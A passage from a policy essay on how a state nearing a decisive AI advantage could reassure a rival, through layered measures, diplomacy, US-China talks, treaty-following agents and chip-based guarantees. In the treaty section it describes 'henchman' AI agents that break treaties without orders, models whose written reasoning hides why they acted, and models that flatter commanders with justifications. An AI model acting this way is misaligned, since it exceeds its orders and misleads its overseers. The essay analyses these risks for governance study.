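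Pieces of evidence can also overlap. Suppose that half of aggressive governments are impatient and would refuse to appoint the moderate generals. Once the president has appointed them, the rival knows that the government is either restrained or patiently aggressive. A restrained government would certainly make a public pledge next, but so would nine out of ten patient aggressors. The pledge therefore cuts the odds of aggression by only a tenth, and the overall risk falls from 10.7% to 10.1%, so the rival still attacks. The rival would learn more from a law that constrained the president, because a patient aggressor may be willing to make appointments and promises but not to give up control.

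A change of leaders can make all the evidence about the current government obsolete. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a restrained government will have become aggressive by the time the advantage arrives, and no chance of the reverse. If the appointments and the law are only evidence of the current government's aims, this possibility raises the risk after both measures from 6.8% to 10.5%. Another measure that halved the odds that the current government is aggressive would reduce the risk to 8.2%. But if the advantage were certain to arrive, no evidence about the current government could bring the risk below 20%, so the package would also need measures that restrain its successors.

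The power shift itself can weaken penalties. Suppose a state is certain to gain the advantage and has a 60% chance of being aggressive. It faces two penalties of 8, either of which would be enough to restrain it, and each has a 20% chance of losing its force before the state decides. If unrelated events would disable them, both fail only 4% of the time and the rival faces a risk of 2.4%. If one breakthrough in AI would disable both, the risk is 12%, the same as with one penalty. A single breakthrough could do this, since it might help a state deceive monitors and seize its deposits while making it indifferent to foreign goodwill.

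Measures can also fail together because the same people control them. Downer mentions a Lockheed L-1011 on which multiple engines failed because the same mechanics had serviced all three and left the seals off the oil lines each time. A president who had appointed the generals, made the pledge and ordered limits on military AI could reverse all three decisions in a day. Nuclear weapons handlers guard against a traitor with a two-person rule, and according to Bunn, the forces that guard Russia's nuclear weapons require three people. A state could apply the same idea to restraint by giving its legislature or a foreign custodian control of some measures.

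Engineers make backups different from one another so that they are less likely to fail together. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Experiments that Downer cites found that diverse designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if their failures were independent. Designers with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and even very different designs may have to work in the same storm. A package that mixes laws, deposits and monitoring should therefore reassure the rival more than three presidential statements would, but the rival would be wrong to multiply the measures' failure rates as if the failures were unrelated.

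### When another measure does harm

Some additional measures do more harm than good. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites, but Scott Sagan warned in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could increase the danger. In extracts reproduced by Farnam Street, he gives three reasons: an addition may create a new fault that disables everything, people may do less because they expect others to act, and an organisation may take greater risks because it feels safer.

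Downer illustrates the danger of a new fault with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%. With four it is 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the benefit of more backups. One of the more speculative measures that Patell and Guest discuss is a switch that would automatically cut power to important military data centres if the United States launched a first strike. It has a similar flaw, because an enemy that could forge evidence of a strike could use the switch to disable those centres.

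False alarms are a more ordinary weakness. Suppose each of the three monitors has a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a state that has kept its promise, and a single accusation forfeits the deposit of 10. An innocent state then has a 14.3% chance of losing the deposit. Its expected loss is 1.4, which is more than it would lose in a preventive war, so it would refuse the arrangement. False alarms also weaken the deterrent. An aggressive state now expects to lose 1.4 even if it keeps its promise, so exploitation adds only 7.3 to its expected losses, which is less than its gain of 8.

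The parties could instead require two of the three monitors to agree. This would reduce the chance of a wrongful forfeit to 0.7%, but the monitors would then confirm only half of real violations. To restore the deterrent, each monitor would have to catch about 72% of violations on its own, so a few good monitors may be better than many mediocre ones.

A measure can also frighten the rival by revealing a new capability. Patell and Guest consider stricter congressional oversight of Special Access Programs, the security rules that protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. New rules for weapons that AI had helped to design would be a sign of restraint, but they might also suggest that such weapons were on the way. Suppose the new rules halve the odds of aggression, but also raise the rival's estimate that the United States will get the advantage, if it is possible, from 50% to 80%. Together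 with the appointments, they leave a risk of

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.273 = 10.9\%.$$

This is slightly more than the 10.7% risk with the appointments alone. If the rules also shared the appointments' weakness and cut the odds by only a tenth, the risk would be 16.1%, and the government would have done better with neither measure.

Patell and Guest think the benefits of such rules probably outweigh this danger, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage and might concern a lesser weapon. That seems right if the rival's estimate changes little. In the version where the rules halve the odds, the rival waits as long as its estimate doesn't rise above 73%. The government should still consider how each measure will affect its rival's beliefs about American capabilities as well as intentions.

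It is harder to estimate how much people will slacken when others share their task. In one of Sagan's models, the first guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn objected that there were no public data on the size of this effect. If each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, a larger force does much better and never becomes useless. Bunn finds this assumption more plausible because experienced operators around the world employ large numbers of guards.

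His milder rule would still be a problem for the monitors, which have to catch 80% of violations for a forfeit of 10 to be enough. If each additional monitor reduces the others' detection rates by 5%, three monitors catch 83% and the deterrent holds. If the reduction is 15%, no number of monitors can catch more than 78%. A package with several inspectors should therefore give each one separate duties, so that none can assume another has done the work.

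Bunn adds that people can be braver when they have more support. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose. They might fight if the guard force were stronger. An inspector might be more willing to accuse a powerful government if a court and a legislature were ready to support the accusation. Measures that strengthen each other in this way could be worth more together than the calculations above suggest.

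Sagan's remaining worry is that backups make people reckless. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened a rubber seal and its backup on a booster rocket and both failed. Four senior managers at the company that built the booster had supported delaying the launch, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them about the backup seal. A government with an impressive package of measures might similarly race towards a decisive advantage because it assumed that its rival was no longer afraid. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's hypotheses, the common fault and the slackening of effort. The simulation did not show that recklessness alone makes additional guards counterproductive, so this is the weakest of the three objections.

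### Conditions for layering

These examples suggest that a package can reassure a rival when its parts cannot, under six conditions:

- The measures have different causes of failure, so that no single breakthrough, deception or election defeats them all.
- Their functions are complementary. Some provide evidence about the current government, others penalise its successors, and others detect violations early enough for the penalties to matter.
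- No single person can revoke everything.
- At least one measure is costly for an aggressor to copy, and costs a restrained state much less.
- No measure creates a serious new vulnerability for either side, or reveals so much capability that it alarms the rival more than it reassures it.
- The rival is close to the threshold at which it would rather wait than attack.

A state can design its package with most of these conditions in mind, but it has little control over how close its rival is to the threshold. If a preventive war might become nuclear and would be half as bad for the rival as exploitation, the threshold would be 50%, and a rival that saw a 15% risk would wait without any package. If exploitation were a hundred times as bad as the war, the rival would attack at any risk above 1%. Reassuring it would then take six independent measures that each halved the odds of aggression, or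 eight if the advantage were certain. A state may not find that many, because it has only a few branches of government that can check one another and few foreign custodians that both sides would trust.

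## What can diplomacy add, and does it help to move in steps?

Talking is the easiest measure for a state to add to a package, and for the same reason a rival learns little from it. Suppose an American envoy tells Beijing in private that the United States would never use AI to end China's independence. A restrained government would send this message because it is true, and an aggressive one would send it to avoid a preventive war. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making them and faces no penalty if they turn out to be false. If both kinds of government are equally likely to give the assurance, hearing it should not make the rival any less worried, however often it is repeated.

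Cheap talk is more useful when both sides want the listener to know the truth. If an American AI system accidentally broke into a Chinese power station, Washington would want Beijing to know it was an accident, and Beijing would want to know too, because neither side gains from fighting over a mistake. A promise not to exploit an advantage is harder to believe, because an aggressive state has much to gain from fooling the listener.

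### What talks can still do

Patell and Guest nevertheless see four uses for diplomacy. They count both official talks and "Track II" meetings as diplomacy. In Track II meetings, people such as academics and former officials talk without formally representing their governments.

Talks provide some evidence about a state's aims. If American officials emphasise the same peaceful goals for years, a benign reading of their intentions becomes more likely. The effect is small if an aggressive government can coach its officials to give the same message. The rival in the earlier example sees a 25% chance that the strong state gets the advantage and a 60% chance that the state would then exploit it, which makes the overall risk 15%. If a restrained government would certainly keep up the friendly message, and an aggressive one would manage it nine times out of ten, hearing the message lowers the 60%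 to 57.4% and the overall risk to 14.4%, so the rival still attacks.

Talks can also draw attention to shared interests. If American AI helped to eradicate a disease, China would benefit as well, and a war might cost it that benefit. Let $b$ be what the rival gains from American AI if it waits and the United States does not exploit it. With $c$ as the cost of war, $V_B$ as the loss from exploitation and $p$ as its probability, the rival waits if

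$$pV_B - (1-p)b \leq c, \quad \text{or} \quad p \leq \frac{c+b}{V_B+b}.$$

With the earlier values $c = 1$ and $V_B = 10$, a benefit of 1 raises the threshold from 10% to 18%. The rival that saw a 15% risk would then wait, even though its opinion of American aims had not changed. This works only if the rival believes it will receive the benefit, so Washington would do better to share some of it early than to describe it.

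Diplomats also negotiate the terms of more demanding measures, such as who will hold a deposit, what would forfeit it and which sites monitors may visit. This is probably the most important of diplomacy's four uses, because a deposit or a monitor can reassure a rival that does not believe what the diplomats say.

Talks can also help a government find out whether its reassurance is working. Patell and Guest add that regular contact gives the rival new evidence as leaders and their aims change. But a rival planning an attack would hide its fears, and one with no such plan might exaggerate them to win concessions. Patell and Guest warn that Washington might discover too late that its promises had failed.

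### Do people punish broken promises?

A public promise is more credible if someone will punish the leader for breaking it. Most research on this punishment, known as audience costs, concerns leaders who threaten war and then back down, but a few experiments have tested promises of peace.

*Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy and colleagues, 2015) argues that voters who dislike inconsistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it. In a survey experiment, Americans disapproved more of a president who broke such a promise. Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect, so whether voters punish a broken promise may depend on the period and the conflict.

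Foreign observers may punish a state by no longer trusting it. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, by Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, reports a March 2018 survey of 1,028 Americans about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China threatened to harass American forces if Washington refused, and promised peaceful relations otherwise. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger military in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

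On a scale from 0 to 4, a good record raised the credibility of China's promise by 0.34 points, while military superiority lowered it by 0.18. Superiority made China's threat more credible, by 0.40 points, but China's record had no measurable effect on the threat's credibility. Respondents were about 13% less willing to resist the demand if China had a good record. A state can therefore gain some trust by behaving well, without making its threats less credible, though the record explained only about 2% of the variation in how people judged the promise. The superiority in the scenario was only regional, far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

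In that experiment, the version of China with a bad record had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to its aggression more than to the broken agreement. A later experiment, which Patell and Guest cite in support of audience costs, held the behaviour constant. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half of them also read that the build-up broke an earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. Reading this lowered their belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share likely to believe them fell by 18 percentage points. Belief in Japan's commitments fell by only 0.16 points. Learning of the broken commitment did not measurably reduce respondents' willingness to work with either government.

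The leniency towards Japan is a bad sign for the credibility of an American promise to China. If the United States ended China's independence, China could no longer punish it, so any penalty for breaking the promise would have to come from other countries, above all American allies. If people in those allied countries resemble the respondents, they would be the most inclined to excuse the breach.

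For a penalty to make the promise credible, the rival must also be able to see it. *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,404 Americans, who correctly recognised that a foreign leader would face disapproval at home for backing down from a threat. This does not show whether Chinese officials would expect Americans to punish a president for breaking a promise of peace.

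The power shift problem makes all these penalties less reliable. Cebul and colleagues describe a reputation as a kind of collateral, since a state keeps its word today so that others will trust it in future dealings. A state that no longer needs such dealings has no reputational reason to keep its word.

Reputation may not survive a change of government either. Cebul and colleagues mention Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then signed treaties that reassured Germany's neighbours. This delayed an alliance between France and Russia for decades, but his successors undid his work. The American record also includes Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme after receiving assurances in 2003 that Washington would not press for regime change. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime.

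### Dividing a promise into small steps

States that do not trust each other can start with a small step. Schelling (1980, first published in 1960) illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to let the other pay first and then keep its own money. If they divide their gifts into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

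Suppose two states exchange concessions that the giver values at 10 and the receiver values at 20. If they do this all at once, a state that cheats has a net gain of 20 instead of 10. If they divide the exchange into ten equal rounds, a state that cheats in the first round gains only 1 extra and loses the net gain of 1 it would have made in each of the other nine.

Small steps work less well towards the end. A state that cheats in the tenth round saves 1 and loses nothing, because no rounds are left. If both sides foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Small steps therefore work best between states that expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely. A decisive strategic advantage would create a last round, when the temptation to cheat would be greatest.

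The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a policy of small steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction". One state publicly announces a modest concession, invites the other to respond, and carries out the concession on schedule whether or not the other has agreed to reciprocate. The concession should be easy to check and must not weaken the first state's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. That state takes greater risks only as the other responds, and varies the subject and place of its initiatives.

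President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. Within two months, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. But the superpowers had completed large series of tests the year before, so a pause was not a great sacrifice.

Two American AI companies followed a similar pattern in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it, without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Competitors give something up when they let outsiders see their work, so these commitments are more than words if the companies carry them out. But both companies answer to American courts and neither fears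 that the other will conquer it, so the exchange is only weak evidence of what rival states could do.

### Why a step has to be risky

Osgood's first steps are safe, so an aggressive state might take them too. Kydd (2000) shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other with costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. The step has to be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not a trustworthy one, as with the first meeting in the game described earlier.

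Osgood's advice and Kydd's are compatible if the concessions grow over time. Small concessions first establish that the two sides can deal with each other and check the results. Later ones are large enough that an aggressor would be unwilling to make them. A government that made only small concessions would have a long record of cooperation but would have shown little about its aims.

### Gorbachev's steps, 1985 to 1990

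Kydd applies his model to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took a series of steps of very different kinds to reassure the West.

| Date | Soviet step | Would an aggressive state have taken it? |
|---|---|---|
| **August 1985** | Stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same | Quite possibly, because it could resume testing at any time |
| **December 1987** | Signed a treaty under which it destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and let inspectors check | Less likely, though it kept many other weapons that could reach the same targets |
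| **December 1988** | Announced a cut of 500,000 troops and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from eastern Europe | Unlikely, because it would need such forces to invade western Europe |
| **February 1989** | Completed its withdrawal from Afghanistan | Possibly, because it was not winning the war |
| **Late 1989** | Let communist governments in eastern Europe fall without sending in troops | Very unlikely, because it would lose the territory it dominated |
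| **1990** | Accepted a united Germany in NATO | Very unlikely, because the change would be hard to reverse |

The halt in testing followed Osgood's rules closely, since Gorbachev announced it, invited a response and extended it several times. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The later steps had more effect, as Kydd's theory would predict. The tank divisions mattered especially because they were useful for attack, and Gorbachev also promised to withdraw units equipped for assault river crossings. Even so, President George H. W. Bush began 1989 with a long review of policy towards Moscow and only gradually accepted that the Soviet Union had changed.

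Scholars who emphasise material power, such as William Wohlforth, argue instead that the Soviet Union retreated because its economy was stagnating and it could no longer afford its army or its allies. If any Soviet leader would have had to retreat, the retreat was not evidence of Gorbachev's aims, and the West felt safer simply because its enemy had become weaker.

Soviet weakness probably explains why Gorbachev wanted to end the rivalry, but it does not fully explain how far he went. The Soviet army had crushed revolts in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and in 1989 it still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany. A more aggressive leader could have cut spending elsewhere and kept eastern Europe by force, at least for a time. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that one can tell the end of the Cold War as a story of developing trust. American leaders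 may also have relied on evidence from inside the Soviet Union. On one reading of the record, their belief that the Cold War was ending followed Gorbachev's domestic political reforms more closely than his foreign policy or the decline in Soviet power.

The case is still a poor guide to the hardest part of the AI problem, because Gorbachev led a declining state. A declining state's promise of restraint becomes easier to believe each year, since the state is losing the power to break it. The United States would be promising restraint while its power grew.

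Gorbachev's record gives more reason to think that restraint can survive a change of leader. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow him and failed within three days. By then Soviet troops had left Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and the hardliners could not easily have sent them back even if the coup had succeeded. A physical withdrawal can outlast the leader who ordered it because it is harder to reverse than a halt in testing, which a new leader can end with one order.

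### When the advantage arrives suddenly

Gorbachev's steps took about five years, and Western governments had time to check each one before responding to the next. A sudden breakthrough in AI might not leave enough time for this. In the earlier example of a rival that was certain the advantage was coming, bringing the risk of aggression below 10% took four independent measures, each of which halved the odds. If each measure takes a year to negotiate, carry out and check, completing them one after another takes four years. If the advantage arrives after two years, the rival still sees a 27% risk when its last chance to attack comes.

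The prospect of a sudden breakthrough also weakens cooperation before it happens. Suppose each round of cooperation is worth $g$ to the strong state, and that by cheating it could gain $T$ once and end the exchange. If the chance that the advantage arrives before the next round is always $h$, the state can expect $(1-h)/h$ further rounds. Leaving aside the danger that cheating would provoke a war, the state keeps cooperating if

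$$T \leq g\,\frac{1-h}{h}.$$

If the state would gain 3 by cheating and each round is worth 1, it cooperates as long as $h$ is at most 25%. If $h$ is 50%, it expects only one more round, so it cheats now.

These problems favour starting early, and so does the logic of costly signals. Let $A$ be the chance that the strong state gets the advantage, and let $V_D$ be what an aggressive state would gain by exploiting it. If the rival will attack unless the state takes a certain step, an aggressive state will pay up to

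$$c + AV_D$$

to take it. With $c = 1$ and $V_D = 8$, it will pay up to 9 if the advantage is certain, but only up to 3 if the chance is 25%. A concession that would cost an aggressor 4 and a restrained state less than 1 therefore distinguishes them while the advantage is doubtful, but not once it is certain.

Evidence from an early step has more time to go out of date, because later leaders may have other aims. The best early steps would therefore be hard to reverse, like Gorbachev's withdrawal from eastern Europe. But a state might reasonably hesitate to take such a step over a technology that may never give it the advantage.

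### The United States and China

The United States and China have so far taken only small diplomatic steps on AI. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had announced a plan to hand that decision to a machine, so they gave up little by agreeing. The statement included no way to check compliance, but it gave later negotiators a starting point.

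President Trump and Xi went further in Washington in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a dialogue on what the Trump administration calls "superintelligence", with the next exchange due by November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

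Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue there. China's account of the leaders' meeting included promises of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability", but the two sides announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

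These agreements mainly address accidents and loss of control, where the two countries want much the same thing. The incident channel could be valuable for that purpose, even though a dishonest government could send the same messages as easily as an honest one. But a rule that humans must make military decisions does not stop a human from deciding to subjugate a rival. An exchange of testing methods might eventually reveal more about each side's aims, if it required them to expose something they would rather keep secret.

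George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) that the governments might start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, to build trust. Osgood would have approved of this as a first step. By Kydd's standard, Beijing would learn almost nothing from a soybean deal about how Washington would use a decisive advantage, because an aggressive American government would also want to sell soybeans.

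American policy is also working against reassurance. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. The rules are compatible with restraint as Patell and Guest use the term, since a restrained state may still try to stay ahead in AI. But they may make Beijing think the United States is more likely to get the advantage. If Beijing's estimate of that chance rose from 50% to 75%, its estimate of the chance that Washington would then exploit the advantage would have to fall from 60% to 40% to leave the overall risk unchanged.

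Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump had two years left in office, and a friendship between the two presidents gives Beijing no assurance about his successor.

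## How far can technical measures bind a state?

Technical measures are attractive because a limit built into a machine might outlast the leaders who agreed to it. A new president can replace generals and drop policies in a day, but could not so easily change how millions of computer chips behave. Engineers could put such a limit in an AI model, in the chips that run the model, or in the weapons it helps to build or control. The rival then has to be able to check that the limit exists and that the state has not secretly bypassed it.

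### Writing sovereignty into AI models

AI developers write a model specification, or model spec, that describes how they want a model to behave. They then train the model to follow it, for instance by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Patell and Guest suggest that American specs should include respect for the sovereignty of other countries, which the United States has already pledged in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 statement with China. A model that followed such a spec might help a general plan how to supply a base but not how to overthrow a foreign government.

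Publishing the spec would be only weak evidence of American aims, because an aggressive government could publish the same one. Patell and Guest think publication would still provide some evidence, even if officials could easily get around the spec. The evidence would be stronger if the government could change the spec only through a slow, public procedure, but that depends more on institutions than on engineering.

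An ambitious technical commitment would be a foreclosure guarantee, under which every American AI system would refuse to help end another country's independence. Trained refusals are not yet reliable enough for that. Even if they were, whoever holds a model can retrain it, so Chinese inspectors who tested a model in March would not know how the version in use in June behaved.

### Treaties that AI agents follow

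Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose using the text of a treaty in much the same way. They adapt law-following AI, an idea that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues introduced in 2025, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* (2026). The proposal concerns AI agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out largely on their own. A treaty-following agent would do what its government asked unless doing so would breach a particular treaty.

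Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one way to build such an agent with existing reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Before accepting a goal or taking an action, the agent would search for treaty provisions that it might breach and work out their plausible meanings. If the text was unclear, it could consult the rulings of a tribunal named in the treaty. It would then estimate the likelihood of a breach and refuse if this exceeded the legal risk that the treaty allowed. For example, an officer might tell the agent to map the control systems of a foreign power grid. If the limit were 5% and the agent put the chance of a breach at 30%, it would decline and perhaps suggest something lawful. To save computing power, it could reserve the full analysis for doubtful cases.

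The best argument for this proposal is that ordinary AI agents may make promises between states less believable. Some human officials refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and others worry about prosecution or foreign sanctions. An AI agent loyal to its government but indifferent to the law, which Maas and Olasunkanmi call a "henchman", would lack these restraints. It might even break a treaty without orders if it judged that this would help its government. Foreign governments could hardly tell whether a henchman had acted on orders, and many would assume that it had. A restrained state would therefore have a reason to make its agents follow treaties, even if this fell far short of a guarantee.

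The evidence that AI can do the legal work is mixed. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The entries received average to superior marks, a few of them nearly perfect, but the judges found their legal analysis weaker than their organisation and clarity. Maas and Olasunkanmi report experiments in which Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more worrying fault. Models could describe the right method for identifying customary international law and give a plausible answer, but they had not used the method. Instead, they had searched the general literature and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations.

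An agent's written reasoning may be a poor guide to why it acted. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an agent might write a scholarly justification for whatever its commander already wanted. *Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a "technical gap" here, because the proposal assumes that an agent can reflect on the law and decide to refuse.

Governments would also have to agree on which agents the treaty covered. If it bound only the defence department's agents, officials could give a forbidden task to another department's agents. If it bound every agent in the country, the rival would have far more to check. Each side could test the agents that the other presented for inspection, but would learn nothing from those tests about agents that the other kept hidden.

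### Guarantees in the chips

Governments can copy and retrain software in secret, but advanced AI chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would have access to the data and instructions going to and from the chip, and could sign statements about the chip's work. For example, it could certify that a training run had used less computation than an agreed limit without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret signing key, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

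States could use these devices only to check each other, or also to enforce rules. If the devices enforced rules, a chip would block any computation that broke them, and several governments would have to sign any change to the rules, so a future American president could not lift the restrictions alone. This would directly address the type shift problem, which neither a model spec nor a public pledge can do.

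*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee that the devices might support. A balance-of-power guarantee would keep one state from getting too far ahead, for example by capping the size of training runs. The leading state could also install its model on protected chips in the rival's country, where the rival could use it privately and permanently but could not copy it. A sovereignty guarantee is much closer to restraint but much harder to build. It would let the leading state stay ahead while preventing it from threatening anyone's independence.

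Some promises are hard to verify by technical means, partly because the computation on a chip doesn't reveal what people will do with the results. Searching a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A promise not to develop technology that could defeat a rival's nuclear forces is even harder to verify, because nobody can list all such technologies in advance. Aarne and Petrie think that verifying it in the long term would mean monitoring a country's entire research system. They suggest that this might become less far-fetched if AI systems on protected chips did most of the research, though it would still be very intrusive.

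The lagging state also has a strategic reason to refuse. It would let its rival grow in exchange for limits on the weapons that people can foresee today. By the time an unforeseen weapon appeared, the lagging state might be too weak to bargain over it. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect lagging states to demand a balance of power while they still have some leverage. If they are right, Beijing might reject even an excellent sovereignty guarantee from Washington.

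A state that can make its own chips could also leave the arrangement by producing unrestricted ones. This would take time, and others could react, so the devices would delay such a state more than bind it. Petrie and colleagues use a simple game to estimate when a broad agreement of this kind would hold. It is stable if a state that broke it would have at most a 75% chance of winning the resulting race, if uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and if winning was worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, then breaking it is worth

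$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01,$$

which is almost exactly the same. But a state on the verge of a decisive advantage would have better odds and a larger prize. If it had a 95% chance of winning and valued victory at 3, breaking the agreement would be worth about 2.6. The agreement is therefore least stable in the situation for which a rival most needs it.

Beijing would also need to trust the devices, and it would hardly trust a sealed box that only Americans had designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply one of two processors, and the chip would work only if the two gave the same output. Inspectors could also take finished chips at random and examine them in detail. If they examined one chip in a thousand, their chance of finding at least one of $n$ doctored chips would be

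$$1 - 0.999^n.$$

If inspectors had a 0.1% chance of finding any one doctored chip, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one in a batch of 1,000 and a 99% chance in a batch of 5,000. Someone who wanted to train a forbidden model would probably need a large number of doctored chips and would run a serious risk of discovery. But a single doctored chip might be enough to steal a protected model, and the inspectors would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it.

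The worst failure would be a flaw that let one state disable the restrictions on many chips at once. If repairing the flaw required every government's signature, that state could block the repair by refusing to sign. It would then be the only state free of the restrictions, which would give it an advantage over the rivals the measure was meant to reassure.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they think a very secure one could take several years to develop. Governments would therefore have to start well before they knew whether they needed it.

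### Chips held abroad

Patell and Guest discuss three measures that are more speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept any of them today, and they are not sure that it should.

One measure is escrow, in which a third party holds property and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. In the earlier game, a deposit restrained an aggressive state if the state would lose more by forfeiting it than it would gain from exploitation. With money, the hard part is deciding when to return the deposit. If the United States would recover its deposit in 2040, an aggressive government could wait until 2041 to break the promise.

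AI chips are a better deposit because their owner can use them from a distance. The United States could leave a large number of them in another country indefinitely and still run its models on them. The host country would seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked its rival's independence. The agreement could instead require the host to return the chips a fixed number of years after American AI reached a certain level. The rival would have those years to catch up or negotiate a new settlement.

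A fixed deposit may deter less as the country grows richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The agreement could also set the deposit as a share of all American AI chips. If the United States had ten times as many chips a decade later, ten times as many would be at risk.

However, because the chips are used remotely, an aggressive government could move its most important work to chips at home shortly before attacking, leaving the host with machines the government could do without. The rival would therefore have to monitor how the United States was using the chips as well as where they were. It would also have to believe that a small host country would dare to confiscate chips from a state that had just demonstrated its power.

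### Weapons that fire only in defence

In 1987 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", which Patell and Guest describe as weapons with built-in constraints that limit or prevent their use for attack. In the purest version, a weapon could fire only after its sensors had detected an enemy attack. If such weapons worked, they would move military AI to the bottom row of Jervis's table, where a state can arm itself without looking like an aggressor. States already put locks on nuclear weapons to stop individual officers from launching them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to stop the whole government from using it to attack.

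The rival would need to know that the constraints were real, that nobody could remove them, and that the state was not building unconstrained replacements. Most of the state's arsenal would also have to consist of constrained weapons, because a state with a hundred defensive drones and a thousand ordinary missiles could still attack with the missiles.

The sensors could also be deceived. The weapon's owner could fake an enemy attack to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to favour a test that it secretly knew how to fool. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in narrower constraints that don't require determining who started the war, such as a missile that disables itself when it enters a certain country's airspace.

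Aarne and Petrie imagine a drone whose AI can tell offence from defence and refuses to take part in an attack. They call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. Even people disagree about the difference. For example, a state might describe bombing missile launchers on enemy soil as self-defence.

A purely defensive weapon can make aggression safer for the state that has it. A missile shield fires only at incoming missiles, but a state with a perfect one could attack with its other weapons and block the retaliation. Active shields could therefore reassure a nuclear rival only if the state also limited the weapons it could attack with.

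### Automatic penalties

The remaining proposal, automatic degradation, would lock or destroy some of a state's own assets if it launched a first strike. The power switch for military data centres described earlier is an example. Patell and Guest compare the idea to the UN sanctions lifted under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

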